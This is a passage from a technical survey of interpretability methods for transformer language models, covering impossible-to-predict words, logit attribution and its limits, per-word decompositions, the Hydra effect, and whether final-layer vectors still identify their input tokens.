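Taking the dot product of both sides with z shows that the logit of cat is always half the logit of Paris plus a quarter of the logit of Rome plus a quarter of the logit of dog. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of the other three words always has a logit at least as high as cat's. At best, cat's logit ties with all three, which happens when z is zero. No text can give cat a probability above 0.26.

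The word cat lies strictly inside the triangle formed by the other three words. With more words and more dimensions, the triangle becomes the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Demeter and colleagues proved that, in general, some word on the hull is always at least as probable as any word strictly inside it. They gave the example of "the United States of America". If "America" lay inside the hull, the model could not give it a high probability even after "the United States of", which makes it almost certain to come next.

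The proof assumes that the head adds no constants to the logits. If cat had a constant of 1 and the other words had none, it would rank first whenever z was close to zero.

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Demeter and colleagues trained small language models of an older type, with final vectors of 50, 100 or 200 numbers. In one design, their method classified 6,155 words as interior at 50 dimensions and 2,064 at 200. These counts are poor estimates of how many words were inside the hull, because an exact test was too slow and the team adjusted its approximate one to pick out at least 1,000 words. The probabilities are more informative, because in the 200-dimensional version of that design, the 500 interior words with the highest maximum probabilities on the training text averaged 0.1%, compared with 99% for the top 500 other words.

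*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives an exact test that also accounts for added constants. For each word, a fast search looks for a vector that would put that word first. If the search fails, a slower method called linear programming either finds such a vector or proves that none exists within a generous range of sizes. The test found no impossible words in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, and all 13 came from one collection. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were recognisable word stems, so the effect on translations was probably negligible.

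*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) later applied the test to two more transformer language models and found no impossible words. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues give the geometric reason in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026). In a space with many dimensions, random points are likely to be corners of their own convex hull, even when they far outnumber the dimensions. Grivas and colleagues estimated that 10,000 random unembedding vectors would need only about 30 dimensions to avoid impossible words, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 768.

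A limited number of dimensions rules out most complete rankings of the vocabulary. With cat included, the toy model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders of its four words. Real models can produce only a tiny share of the possible orders, but the restriction mostly seems to affect words far down the list. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a head with random weights can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top-ranked words.

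When a modern model fails to predict a particular word, it is therefore unlikely that the word's position in the prediction head makes it impossible for the word to rank first. The test shows only that some vector would put the word first, and the model may never predict the word because its layers may never produce such a vector.

### Whether this only restates the output

An obvious objection is that none of this explains the prediction. Saying that the model predicted Paris over Rome because z has a positive component along u_Paris − u_Rome only restates in geometric terms that Paris had the higher logit, without explaining why.

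*Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives some support to this objection. It found that scoring the vector at a position against the vocabulary mostly returns the model's prediction for the next token. One experiment compared the vectors at "is" in "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is". Subtracting the second from the first gave capital cities such as Tokyo and London, and the reverse gave currencies such as the yen and the dollar. Each prompt already calls for words of this kind, and they don't show how the model got from "capital" and "Japan" to "Tokyo".

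The best reply is that the identity explains only the last step of the computation, but gives more information about that step than the probabilities do. It gives the exact log-odds that would result if the second number of z fell to zero, which can't be worked out from the probabilities alone. It also separates the information in z that affects a particular choice from information that can be decoded from z but doesn't affect that choice, such as the upper-case marker in the previous section. Finally, it shows that no rewording of the prompt will make cat the top prediction, so a developer who wanted to fix this would have to change the head.

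But the step it explains is the simplest one in the model, and most people who ask "Why Paris?" are asking about what happened earlier. A full answer would have to explain how the layers produced (2, 1) from the text. The identity can't explain that, because it applies to the vector however it was produced, but it does provide a well-defined quantity to trace back through the model.

Tan and colleagues traced the log-odds between the wrong token and the right one back through the layers to the input. For most of the failures they analysed in instruction following, coding and agentic tasks, the trace showed a recognisable fault, such as the model giving too little weight to the words "not allowed to use any commas". Many of the failures in mathematics remained unexplained. In one, a model had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and chose the digit 0 instead of the correct digit, 1. The log-odds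 measure exactly how strongly it preferred the 0, but the mistake was in how it calculated the power.

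## Splitting the final-layer vector into contributions

The log-odds between two words depend only on z, which is computed from the sum of the input embedding and the output of every block. Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, researchers can divide the log-odds into one number for each component or, with further assumptions, one for each input word.

### Direct logit attribution

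Direct logit attribution splits the log-odds into contributions from each component. Suppose that in the toy model a feed-forward block contributed (1.5, −0.5) to z and an attention head contributed (0.5, 1.5). If we ignore the input embedding, these add up to (2, 1). The direction for Paris over Rome is (0, 1), so the block contributes −0.5 to the log-odds of Paris over Rome and the head contributes 1.5.

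| Comparison | Feed-forward block | Attention head | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris over Rome | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Paris over dog | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The preference for Paris over Rome came from the head, and the block slightly reduced it. The head and the block contributed equally to the preference for Paris over dog.

These two vectors already include the effect of the final normalisation. If c is a component's output before that step, its contribution to the log-odds of a over b is

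(g ⊙ c / σ) · (u_a − u_b)

where σ is the root mean square of the complete incoming vector, g holds the learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, keep σ at the value it had in the original run, which makes the contributions add up. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean is linear, so it causes no difficulty, and its offset becomes a separate term in the sum.

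The sum is exact for the actual run, but it doesn't predict what would happen without one of the components, because removing it would change σ. In the earlier normalisation example, the incoming vector was (5, 5), σ was 5 and the learned weights were 2 and 1. The block's part of the vector must then have been (3.75, −2.5), and the head's part (1.25, 7.5). Subtracting the head's contribution of 1.5 from the log-odds leaves −0.5. But if we remove the head's output and recompute, σ falls to 3.19 and the log-odds becomes −0.78.

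A feed-forward block's output is a sum over its neurons, so the same algebra can split it further into one contribution per neuron. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* identifies one GPT-2 neuron that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", and another that favours plural nouns after "these" or "those".

A head's output is likewise a sum over the positions it attends to, but a position's contribution is not the same as its attention weight. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit, so choosing between the heads by attention weight alone would pick the wrong one.

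### Following each word through the layers

The vector at "France" may already contain information from "capital", so splitting the final-layer vector by position does not separate the contributions of individual words. To divide the prediction among the input words, a method has to track each word's contribution through every layer.

Three operations make the final-layer vector difficult to split because they are not linear: normalisation, the softmax that produces the attention weights, and the activation functions that turn each neuron's input into its output in the feed-forward blocks. The usual solution is to record what these operations did in the original run and hold that fixed. The rest of the network then only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed numbers, so each word's share can be calculated separately.

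*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) does this for next-token models. At every position it keeps a separate vector for each input token, plus one for the constants the network adds.

1. At the start, the whole vector at each position belongs to the token at that position.
2. At each normalisation, they divide every token's vector by the standard deviation of the complete vector.
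3. In each attention block, they apply the heads' matrices to every token's vector separately and combine the results using the original attention weights. What a head copies from "France" to "is" therefore keeps its label.
4. In each feed-forward block, they replace each neuron's activation function with its tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at the neuron's actual input. The tangent's slope multiplies every token's share, and its intercept goes to the constants.
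5. After the last layer, the final normalisation and the prediction head turn each token's vector into logits.

The shares and the constants add up exactly to the model's logits because each tangent gives the correct output at the neuron's actual input. Away from that input, the tangent diverges from the neuron's activation function.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) takes similar steps for classifiers such as BERT and continues through the classification head, so every word gets a positive or negative share of each class score. It also holds the attention weights fixed, but it replaces the activation function with a line through the origin and the neuron's operating point, so the line has no intercept. It divides the network's other constants among the words according to how strongly each constant aligns with each word's vector.

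The choice of line affects the result. GELU, a common activation function, turns an input of 1 into 0.84. Suppose 0.6 of this input came from "France" and 0.4 from "capital".

| Method | France | capital | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | 0.65 | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.84 |
| Line through the origin (Modarressi and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.84 |

Both sums are exact, but they give the words different shares. Within a single neuron, the ratio between the words' shares is the same under both methods. The slopes vary between neurons, however, so the two methods could rank the words differently over a whole network. The methods agree for ReLU, a simpler activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

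ALTI-Logit, the method in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, approximates each input word's contribution to a logit. It calculates how much each position's vector adds to the logit through attention in each layer, then estimates what proportion of that vector came from each input word. In the paper's example, one position's vector adds 10 to the logit of "time" and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 5 + 1 = 6.

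Only part of this calculation is exact. If the normalisation and attention weights are held fixed, the positions' contributions add up to what attention added to the logit, apart from constants. But a single proportion can't show which information a word supplied. For example, "Upon" might make up half of a vector without supplying any of the information that favours "time". ALTI-Logit also does not divide up the feed-forward blocks' contributions.

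### The first tests

All three methods did well in 2023 tests on models that are now small and old. In deletion tests by Modarressi and colleagues, masking the words that DecompX ranked highest in film-review sentences reduced BERT's accuracy to 41% on average, compared with 58% for the next best method. Leaving the classification head out of the calculation made the results much worse, more so than leaving out the feed-forward blocks. Without the head, a method can measure how large a word's share of the [CLS] vector is, but not which class that share supports.

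The paper tested whether ALTI-Logit could find the word that determines which output is grammatical. In "A report about the Impressionists has", it identified "report" as the reason for "has" instead of "have", while the gradient and deletion methods did not. Across the datasets, it matched the grammatical evidence better than those methods. As with Yin and Neubig's test, a weakness is that the model may have used other evidence. The paper recommends using ALTI-Logit for debugging, in combination with other methods.

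Oh and Schuler studied a small model called OPT by scoring each word on how far the next word's probability fell when they subtracted that word's share from the logits. The highest-scoring words were usually ones that often occur with the predicted word, as "wedding" does with "groom". When the model predicted a personal pronoun, the highest-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing only 27% of the time. Simply picking the most recent pronoun was correct 37% of the time. The model may have made little use of earlier mentions, or the method may have missed their influence. The three experiments don't show which, because none of them compared the scores with the effect of deleting words from the text.

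### Why an exact sum does not identify a cause

An exact sum is easy to construct, so it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the unembedding matrix and softmax to the vector before and after each block and counts the change in the word's probability as that block's contribution. These changes must add up to the final probability, just as the daily changes in a bank balance add up to the total change. They would still add up if we replaced the intermediate probabilities with random numbers.

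In the toy model, every word has a probability of a third when z is zero. If the feed-forward block comes first, it raises the probability of Paris from 0.33 to 0.37, and the head then raises it to 0.73. If the head comes first, it raises the probability to 0.77, and the block then lowers it to 0.73. The block therefore contributes +0.03 in the first order and −0.04 in the second, though its output is the same. A real model fixes the order of its layers, but a block's contribution still depends on what came before it.

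Lu and colleagues use these numbers to detect statements that contradict the documents a model was given, and report better detection than earlier methods on several models. This use is reasonable because a detector only needs signals that correlate with errors, even if those signals don't cause them.

Splitting the log-odds avoids the problem of order, because the contributions are linear once σ is fixed. But it leaves out each component's effect on later components. McGrath and colleagues distinguish direct and total effects. To measure a component's direct effect, we change its output, keep every other component's output the same, and see how the logit changes. To measure its total effect, we make the same change but let the later layers recompute their outputs. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect.

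McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers would also lose information they use.

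The later layers were compensating. When the team removed an attention layer that strongly supported the predicted word, a later attention layer could increase its own support. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The team named the later attention layer's increased support the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

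If the toy model compensated to the same degree, removing the head would directly lower the log-odds of Paris over Rome by 1.5, but later components would add back 1.05. The log-odds would fall from 1 to 0.55, so Paris would still be more likely than Rome. The head's total effect would be 0.45, compared with a direct effect of 1.5.

Early layers in Chinchilla showed the opposite pattern. They had almost no direct effect but large total effects, because later layers depend on their output. Direct logit attribution would make these early layers look unimportant.

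McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the direct or the total effect identifies the cause, and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation may help. One argument for the direct effect is that the head did supply the 1.5 in the run that took place, and a backup that wasn't needed doesn't change that. However, a developer who disables the head to change the answer will get an effect of 0.45, not 1.5, which favours the total effect. It seems best to use the direct effect to describe how the run reached its result, and the total effect to describe what removing the component would achieve, since a component with a small total effect may still have contributed to the result.

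Direct contributions can still help locate a mechanism if experimenters test the components as a group. Gema and colleagues looked for the heads that retrieve an answer from a long document when the answer requires understanding a passage, not just copying it. They scored each head by how much it added to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 random heads had little effect. With the top heads disabled, the model could still recall facts and do simple arithmetic.

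But only two of the ten highest-scoring heads were also among the top ten by activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt and reruns the model. This could be because the remaining heads can compensate for the loss of one head but not of fifty. Gema and colleagues conclude that the heads on their list matter as a group rather than individually.

They also disabled heads whose contributions to the right answer came mainly from outside the relevant passage. These contributions were large too, but disabling the heads barely affected the answers. A large direct contribution therefore doesn't show that a component is necessary.

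### Layers that cancel each other

Layers also cancel part of each other's output in ordinary runs, when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found this in five of the seven model families it examined, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. If two layers' outputs are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one.

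To test whether the next layer was responding to the earlier one, the team scaled the earlier layer's output by factors from 0 to 2. The larger they made it, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes supplied part of what was missing. They also found that the next layer almost completely reversed some directions in the earlier layer's output and reinforced others.

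The team suggests that a layer produces several possible interpretations and the next layer removes the wrong ones. For example, a layer processing the last part of "1,808,202" might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove two of them. The team did not test this directly.

Cancellation can make a list of contributions misleading. Suppose one layer of the toy model added (0, 4) and the next added (0, −4). The final vector would still be (2, 1), but direct logit attribution would list contributions of 4 and −4 to the log-odds of Paris over Rome, both larger in magnitude than the head's 1.5. Neither would explain the final preference, because they sum to zero. Grouping neighbouring layers would remove the problem here but make the explanation less detailed.

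The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so it should affect direct contributions from the last layers less. It was absent from GPT-2, the main model in ALTI-Logit's tests, so results from GPT-2 may make methods of this kind look more reliable than they are on newer models.

### How words influence attention

Splitting the prediction by word while holding the attention weights fixed also leaves out some of a word's influence. The model computes those weights from the input, so a word can affect the prediction by changing where a head attends, even if the head copies nothing from it.

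Suppose a head at "is" gives "France" an attention weight of 0.9 when the text contains "capital" and 0.1 when it doesn't. At a weight of 1, the information it copies from "France" would add 2 to the log-odds of Paris over Rome. If we hold the attention weights fixed, we assign "France" a contribution of 1.8 through this head and "capital" zero. But deleting "capital" reduces the head's contribution by 1.6, from 1.8 to 0.2. The split omits this effect even though the contributions add up exactly.

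GPT-2 completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that some of its attention heads detect the repeated name and make the heads that copy names to the output attend less to it. The second "Bob" therefore affects the answer partly by changing the attention of those copying heads, and a method that freezes the attention weights leaves out that part of its effect.

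### Methods that include indirect effects

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap by working backwards. The method carries the predicted word's unembedding vector back through the layers, which gives a direction at each point that should raise the word's logit. An input word's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction at that point, and attention heads and neurons are scored similarly. The method also carries the vector back through the calculation of the attention weights, so "capital" can receive a score for directing attention to "France".

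Computing all the scores takes one run of the model and one backward pass. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, this took 129 seconds, while activation patching took about an hour and a half.

The word scores were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two deletion tests, which resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table shows a single score that combines both results, where higher is better. DePass is a 2025 method that carries each part forward through a frozen network, much as Oh and Schuler's method does.

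| Method | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation did best on all three tasks, but it was only slightly better than average attention weights on reading comprehension. Its lead was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. These tests replace embeddings with zeros, so they also have the problem of unnatural inputs.

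The comparison with activation patching is more informative, because patching measures total effects. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 of the model's attention heads both ways on 200 prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads were in the top 20 of both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.905 among the heads with a real effect under patching, but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Splitting the vector into contributions therefore seems to be a good way to find the important heads on this task, though one task can't show that it works in general.

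The scores also no longer add up to the logit, because the linear approximation of softmax in the attention blocks loses part of the total. The measured gap, which would be zero if the scores added up exactly, was 0.73 for this method and 1.01 for a standard gradient method. The method whose scores do add up exactly gives a less accurate explanation.

The method must also divide credit between the content that heads and neurons pass on and the calculations that control them, such as the attention weights. Jantsch and colleagues divide it equally. In their tests, word scores were best when 50% to 70% of the credit went to content, while component scores were best at about 20%. The model's arithmetic doesn't determine the right division, so the choice is based on test results.

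Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, instead divides the credit at each head equally among the content the head copies, what attracted its attention, and what directed its attention. On the prompts about Alice and Bob, UNPACK correctly identified the steering heads as the main influence on where the copying heads attended.

A component's contribution can also differ from its causal effect. Components in GPT-2's first layer made large contributions on these prompts, but they contributed about as much when no name was repeated, which removed the task. The components that earlier patching experiments had identified contributed much less on the prompts without a repeated name. Comparing a prompt with a matched one can therefore separate components that matter for the task from those that contribute with or without it, but not every prompt has a suitable match.

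Results from one model may not carry over to another. In Chen and colleagues' deletion test on GPT-2, an earlier method called Information Flow Routes did almost as well as UNPACK, with scores of 0.084 and 0.085. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests on Llama, the same method did worse than random scores on facts and film reviews. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell whether the change in model or task explains the result.

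### Models built to be split

Instead of dividing up an existing model's vectors afterwards, researchers can build a model whose final vector is a simple sum from the start. *Backpack Language Models* (2023) proposes such a design. The model learns several "sense vectors" for each word in its vocabulary, and these don't depend on the surrounding text. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which applies the design to Chinese characters, gives the final vector at position i as

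o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

Here C(x_j)_ℓ is the ℓth sense vector of the word at position j, and α_ℓij is its weight, which can't be negative. A separate part of the network calculates the weights from the whole text. The prediction head then turns o_i into probabilities as usual.

Suppose "capital" has the sense vector (4, 0) and "France" has (0, 2), and each has a weight of 0.5. The weighted vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 1), add up to the toy model's final vector, (2, 1). "France" contributes all of the log-odds of Paris over Rome. The log-odds of Paris over dog are 5, of which "capital" contributes 4. We can calculate these contributions without freezing a normalisation factor or replacing an activation function with a line.

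The sense vectors also mean the same thing in every text, which isn't guaranteed for the vectors inside an ordinary transformer. Because the weights can't be negative, this sense of "France" always favours Paris over Rome if it has any effect. A developer could inspect the vector before running the model and edit it knowing which words the change would favour.

This clarity limits the model, because everything in the final vector has to come from the sense vectors of individual words. In "not bad", for example, the model can't reverse the vector for "bad", so it has to give the word's negative sense less weight and use other sense vectors to make the phrase positive. The design also can't explain an existing model, so getting these benefits requires training a new one.

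The sum also doesn't explain the weights. If "France" has a weight of 0.5 only because "capital" is in the text, the sum still attributes the whole preference for Paris over Rome to "France". Finding the effect of "capital" requires changing the text or examining the network that calculates the weights, which is not itself a readable sum.

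## Whether a final-layer vector still stands for the word at its position

Software usually labels each final-layer vector with the token at its position, so the fourth vector for "The capital of France is" is labeled "France". Whether that label also describes the vector's contents depends on two easily confused properties, identity and contribution. A vector has kept its word's identity if the vector is enough to identify the word at that position. The word's contribution is how much of the vector came from that word rather than from the rest of the text.

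Suppose the vector at "France" is (1, 9), where the word itself supplied the 1 and the other words supplied the 9. If the first number is always 1 at "France", 2 at "capital" and 3 at "is", that number is enough to identify the word, even though the word supplied only a tenth of the total. A vector can also come entirely from the word at its position without identifying that word. If the layers reduced "France" to a mark meaning "noun", nobody could tell from the vector whether the word was "France" or "capital".

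### Recovering the word from BERT

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured both properties in the 12-layer BERT-base model in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They used 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs used to test whether models recognise paraphrases.

One way to test whether a vector still identifies its token is to train a linear map that turns the vector at each position back into the input embedding at that position, then look up which input embedding in the same text is closest in angle to the result. On texts held out of training, this found the right token for 93% of the last layer's vectors, compared with 1.7% for random guesses. Without the learned map, the lookup worked well up to about the fourth layer and then became steadily worse. The later layers therefore keep most of the information about the word but encode it differently.

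The task is easier than it sounds because the lookup chooses among the tokens of one text, 58 on average, rather than BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000. The input embeddings also include the position encoding, so a map that recovered only the position would still find the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of its position information after the third layer. They also trained maps to recover the neighbouring tokens. These maps did much worse but had some success, so a vector also contains some information about the identities of other words.

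### How much the word contributes

To measure contribution, Brunner and colleagues used gradients. They defined the share of input token i in the vector at position j as

share = ‖∂h_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h_j/∂x_k‖

where x_i is the input embedding at position i and h_j is the vector at position j after the chosen layer. The numerator measures how strongly h_j responds to a tiny change in x_i, and the denominator adds up the same measure for every token in the text.

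| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Vectors in which another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The lookup failed for only 7% of the last layer's vectors, so for at least 23% of them it must have identified the word at that position even though another word contributed more by this measure. Nouns, verbs and adjectives generally contributed a larger share to their own vectors than words such as "the" and "of" did.

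Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's [CLS] vector drew most heavily on the tokens around the boundary between the two input sentences, which they attribute to BERT's pretraining on consecutive passages. They studied BERT before any fine-tuning for classification, so a fine-tuned classifier may draw on other tokens.

### How both results can be true

A small contribution can be enough to identify a word, as in the vector (1, 9). The contribution survives partly because blocks add to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

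Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a position's own vector each attention block preserves. They split the block's output into a part from that vector and a part from all the other positions, then compared the lengths of the two parts. In BERT-base, the other positions contributed 18.8% on average. An estimate from the attention weights alone would have been 97%.

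Small changes to each vector can add up to heavy mixing between words over 12 layers. If every block kept 81.2% of what it received and replaced the rest, about 8% of the original would remain at the end, not far from Brunner and colleagues' 10.7%. The two figures are close partly by luck, because this calculation ignores the feed-forward blocks and treats lengths as amounts.

### Problems with the gradient measure

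The 10.7% figure is less reliable than the 93%. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that a gradient measures how sensitive one vector is to another but ignores the size of the input. Suppose an output is 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 5. The gradients are 3 and 1, so a gets a 75% share, although it contributes only 0.3 of the 5.3 total, or about 6%.

A token's share of the influence on its own position's vector also depends on how many tokens the text has. If each of the other 57 tokens in a 58-token text has 4% as much influence as the position's own token, together they have 2.28 times as much, and the own token's share is 30%. The median share of 30.6% after the first layer is therefore compatible with a word that has about 25 times as much influence as the average other token. Likewise, a share of 10.7% after the last layer means about seven times as much. Kobayashi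 and colleagues add the other positions' vectors together before measuring their length, so contributions in opposite directions cancel, which may be one reason they found less mixing.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes Value Zeroing as an alternative to gradients. The method zeroes the information one token passes to another through attention, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the receiving token's vector changes direction. On sentences where one word decides the grammar, Value Zeroing gave that word more weight than other measures of mixing did, in every layer of BERT.

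*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) proposed ALTI, the predecessor of the ALTI-Logit method in the previous section. ALTI gives a position a larger share the closer its contribution is to the attention block's output. For BERT on film-review sentences, ALTI scored better than gradient lengths on both comprehensiveness (0.317 versus 0.204) and sufficiency (0.044 versus 0.076, where lower is better).

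Both comparisons suggest that gradient lengths measure contribution poorly. Neither provides a corrected value for the 10.7%, because neither measured the shares at ordinary positions. One tested masked words, and the other tested explanations of a classifier's output. As with the methods in the previous section, there may be no single correct way to calculate each word's share. It is safer to conclude that context makes up a substantial part of BERT's final-layer vectors than to rely on a particular percentage.

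### Models that predict the next word

Pretraining encourages BERT to preserve the word at each position. BERT learns to predict the word that belongs at certain positions, and sometimes the input already contains that word, so BERT only has to copy it. A next-token model learns to predict the following word instead. In "The capital of France is", training pushes the final-layer vector at "France" towards predicting "is", and the vector at "of" towards predicting "France". If a final-layer vector in such a model stands for any word, that word is more likely to be the next one than the current one.

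In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tested the effect of the training task by training small transformers with the same architecture, data and initial weights on three different tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words as BERT does, and translating. They then sorted the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster revealed about the token at its position.

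In the next-token model, information about the input word decreased from layer to layer, while information about the next token increased. In the masked-word model, information about the input word decreased at first but recovered in the top two layers. The translation model lost some too, but much less than the next-token model. Only the training task differed between the models, so it must affect how prominent the input word is in the final layer. But clusters capture only the broad arrangement of the vectors, so a word's identity could remain in finer details.

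Results from newer and larger models are more mixed. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to recover the dictionary form of each word, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the accuracy of linear probes was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and lower in later ones. It fell most steeply in encoders such as BERT, and large next-token models retained more of this information, which is the opposite of what Voita and colleagues' results would suggest. The large models' vectors also have several times as many dimensions as BERT's, so they may have more room for information that the prediction doesn't need. The experiment can't separate the effect of vector size from that of the training task.

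Li and Subramani found that the probes did almost as well when each word form had a random label, and they conclude that the probes succeeded mostly through surface correlations, not a general representation of the dictionary form. This matters less for whether a vector still identifies its word, because a probe can reproduce random labels only if the vectors reveal which word form they belong to.

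In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), Rizwan, Haider and colleagues ran a test closer to Brunner and colleagues', using linear probes to pick the input token from the entire vocabulary. In models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before getting worse again near the final layers. The input word is therefore harder to recover from the last layer of a current next-token model than from the first few. *TIDE* (2026) treats this loss as a defect and proposes a model that supplies the token's identity again at every layer, rather than only at the input as standard designs do.

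### Vectors that determine the whole text

Probes can fail to find information that is still present. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a decoder-only model, different texts almost surely produce different final-layer vectors at their last token. "Almost surely" means that if the model's initial weights come at random from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, the probability that any two texts share a vector is zero, and it remains zero after any finite number of standard training steps.

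The proof treats the distance between two texts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only in a region with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two texts different vectors rules out the first possibility. If the texts differ in an early word, for instance, we can choose weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to that word. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume region, and the proof shows that gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

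Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models, counting two vectors as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.62 apart.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the prompt. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2's vectors, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the final-layer vectors at every position, and notes that only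 one text can be correct but computing it efficiently is difficult.

The theorem is compatible with Voita and colleagues' findings, because two vectors can differ enough to distinguish their texts and still fall into the same cluster. But it gives no special reason to label a vector with its own word. The vector at "is" determines the whole of "The capital of France is", so it identifies "capital" and "France" as surely as "is". The theorem also holds for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about any of these words. An ISBN similarly identifies a book without containing any of its text. Whatever reveals the word may also have no effect on the prediction head's output, as with the upper-case marker in the toy model.

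### What the label allows someone to conclude

Labelling a final-layer vector "France" always correctly identifies the position where the model computed it. For BERT, a trained map could probably also use the vector to pick out "France" from the other words in the text. For a next-token model, this needs to be tested on the model in question, since results vary with the model, the layer and the kind of probe.

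Labeling a final-layer vector with the word at its position does not show that the vector's properties come from that word. If the vector at "France" gives a high score to some class or word, the reason may be another word in the input, such as "capital". Methods that apply the prediction head to every input word's vector would still attribute that score to "France". An experimenter can test this by replacing only "France", then replacing only the other words, and comparing how much the score changes in each case.

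In a next-token model, labeling a final-layer vector with the word at its position is least informative at the position used to make the prediction. In "The capital of France is", the vector that produces "Paris" is labeled "is", and it would have the same label if the text were about Italy and the answer were "Rome".

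## Scoring every input word with the prediction head

A text classifier applies its prediction head to one final-layer vector, usually the one at [CLS]. The vectors at the other positions have the same dimension, so the head can score them too. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) uses these scores to explain predictions. Its LogAt method (short for "logit attribution") applies the head to every token's final-layer vector and uses the logit of the predicted class as the token's attribution. Its NormXLogit method multiplies that logit by the norm of the token's input embedding.

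Both methods are fast, and they did better than established methods in some deletion tests. But they credit each vector's score to the word at its position, although much of the vector may come from other words.

### How to calculate the scores

For a head with one layer, the formulas are

LogAt(i) = w_c·h_i + b_c

NormXLogit(i) = ‖x_i‖ × LogAt(i)

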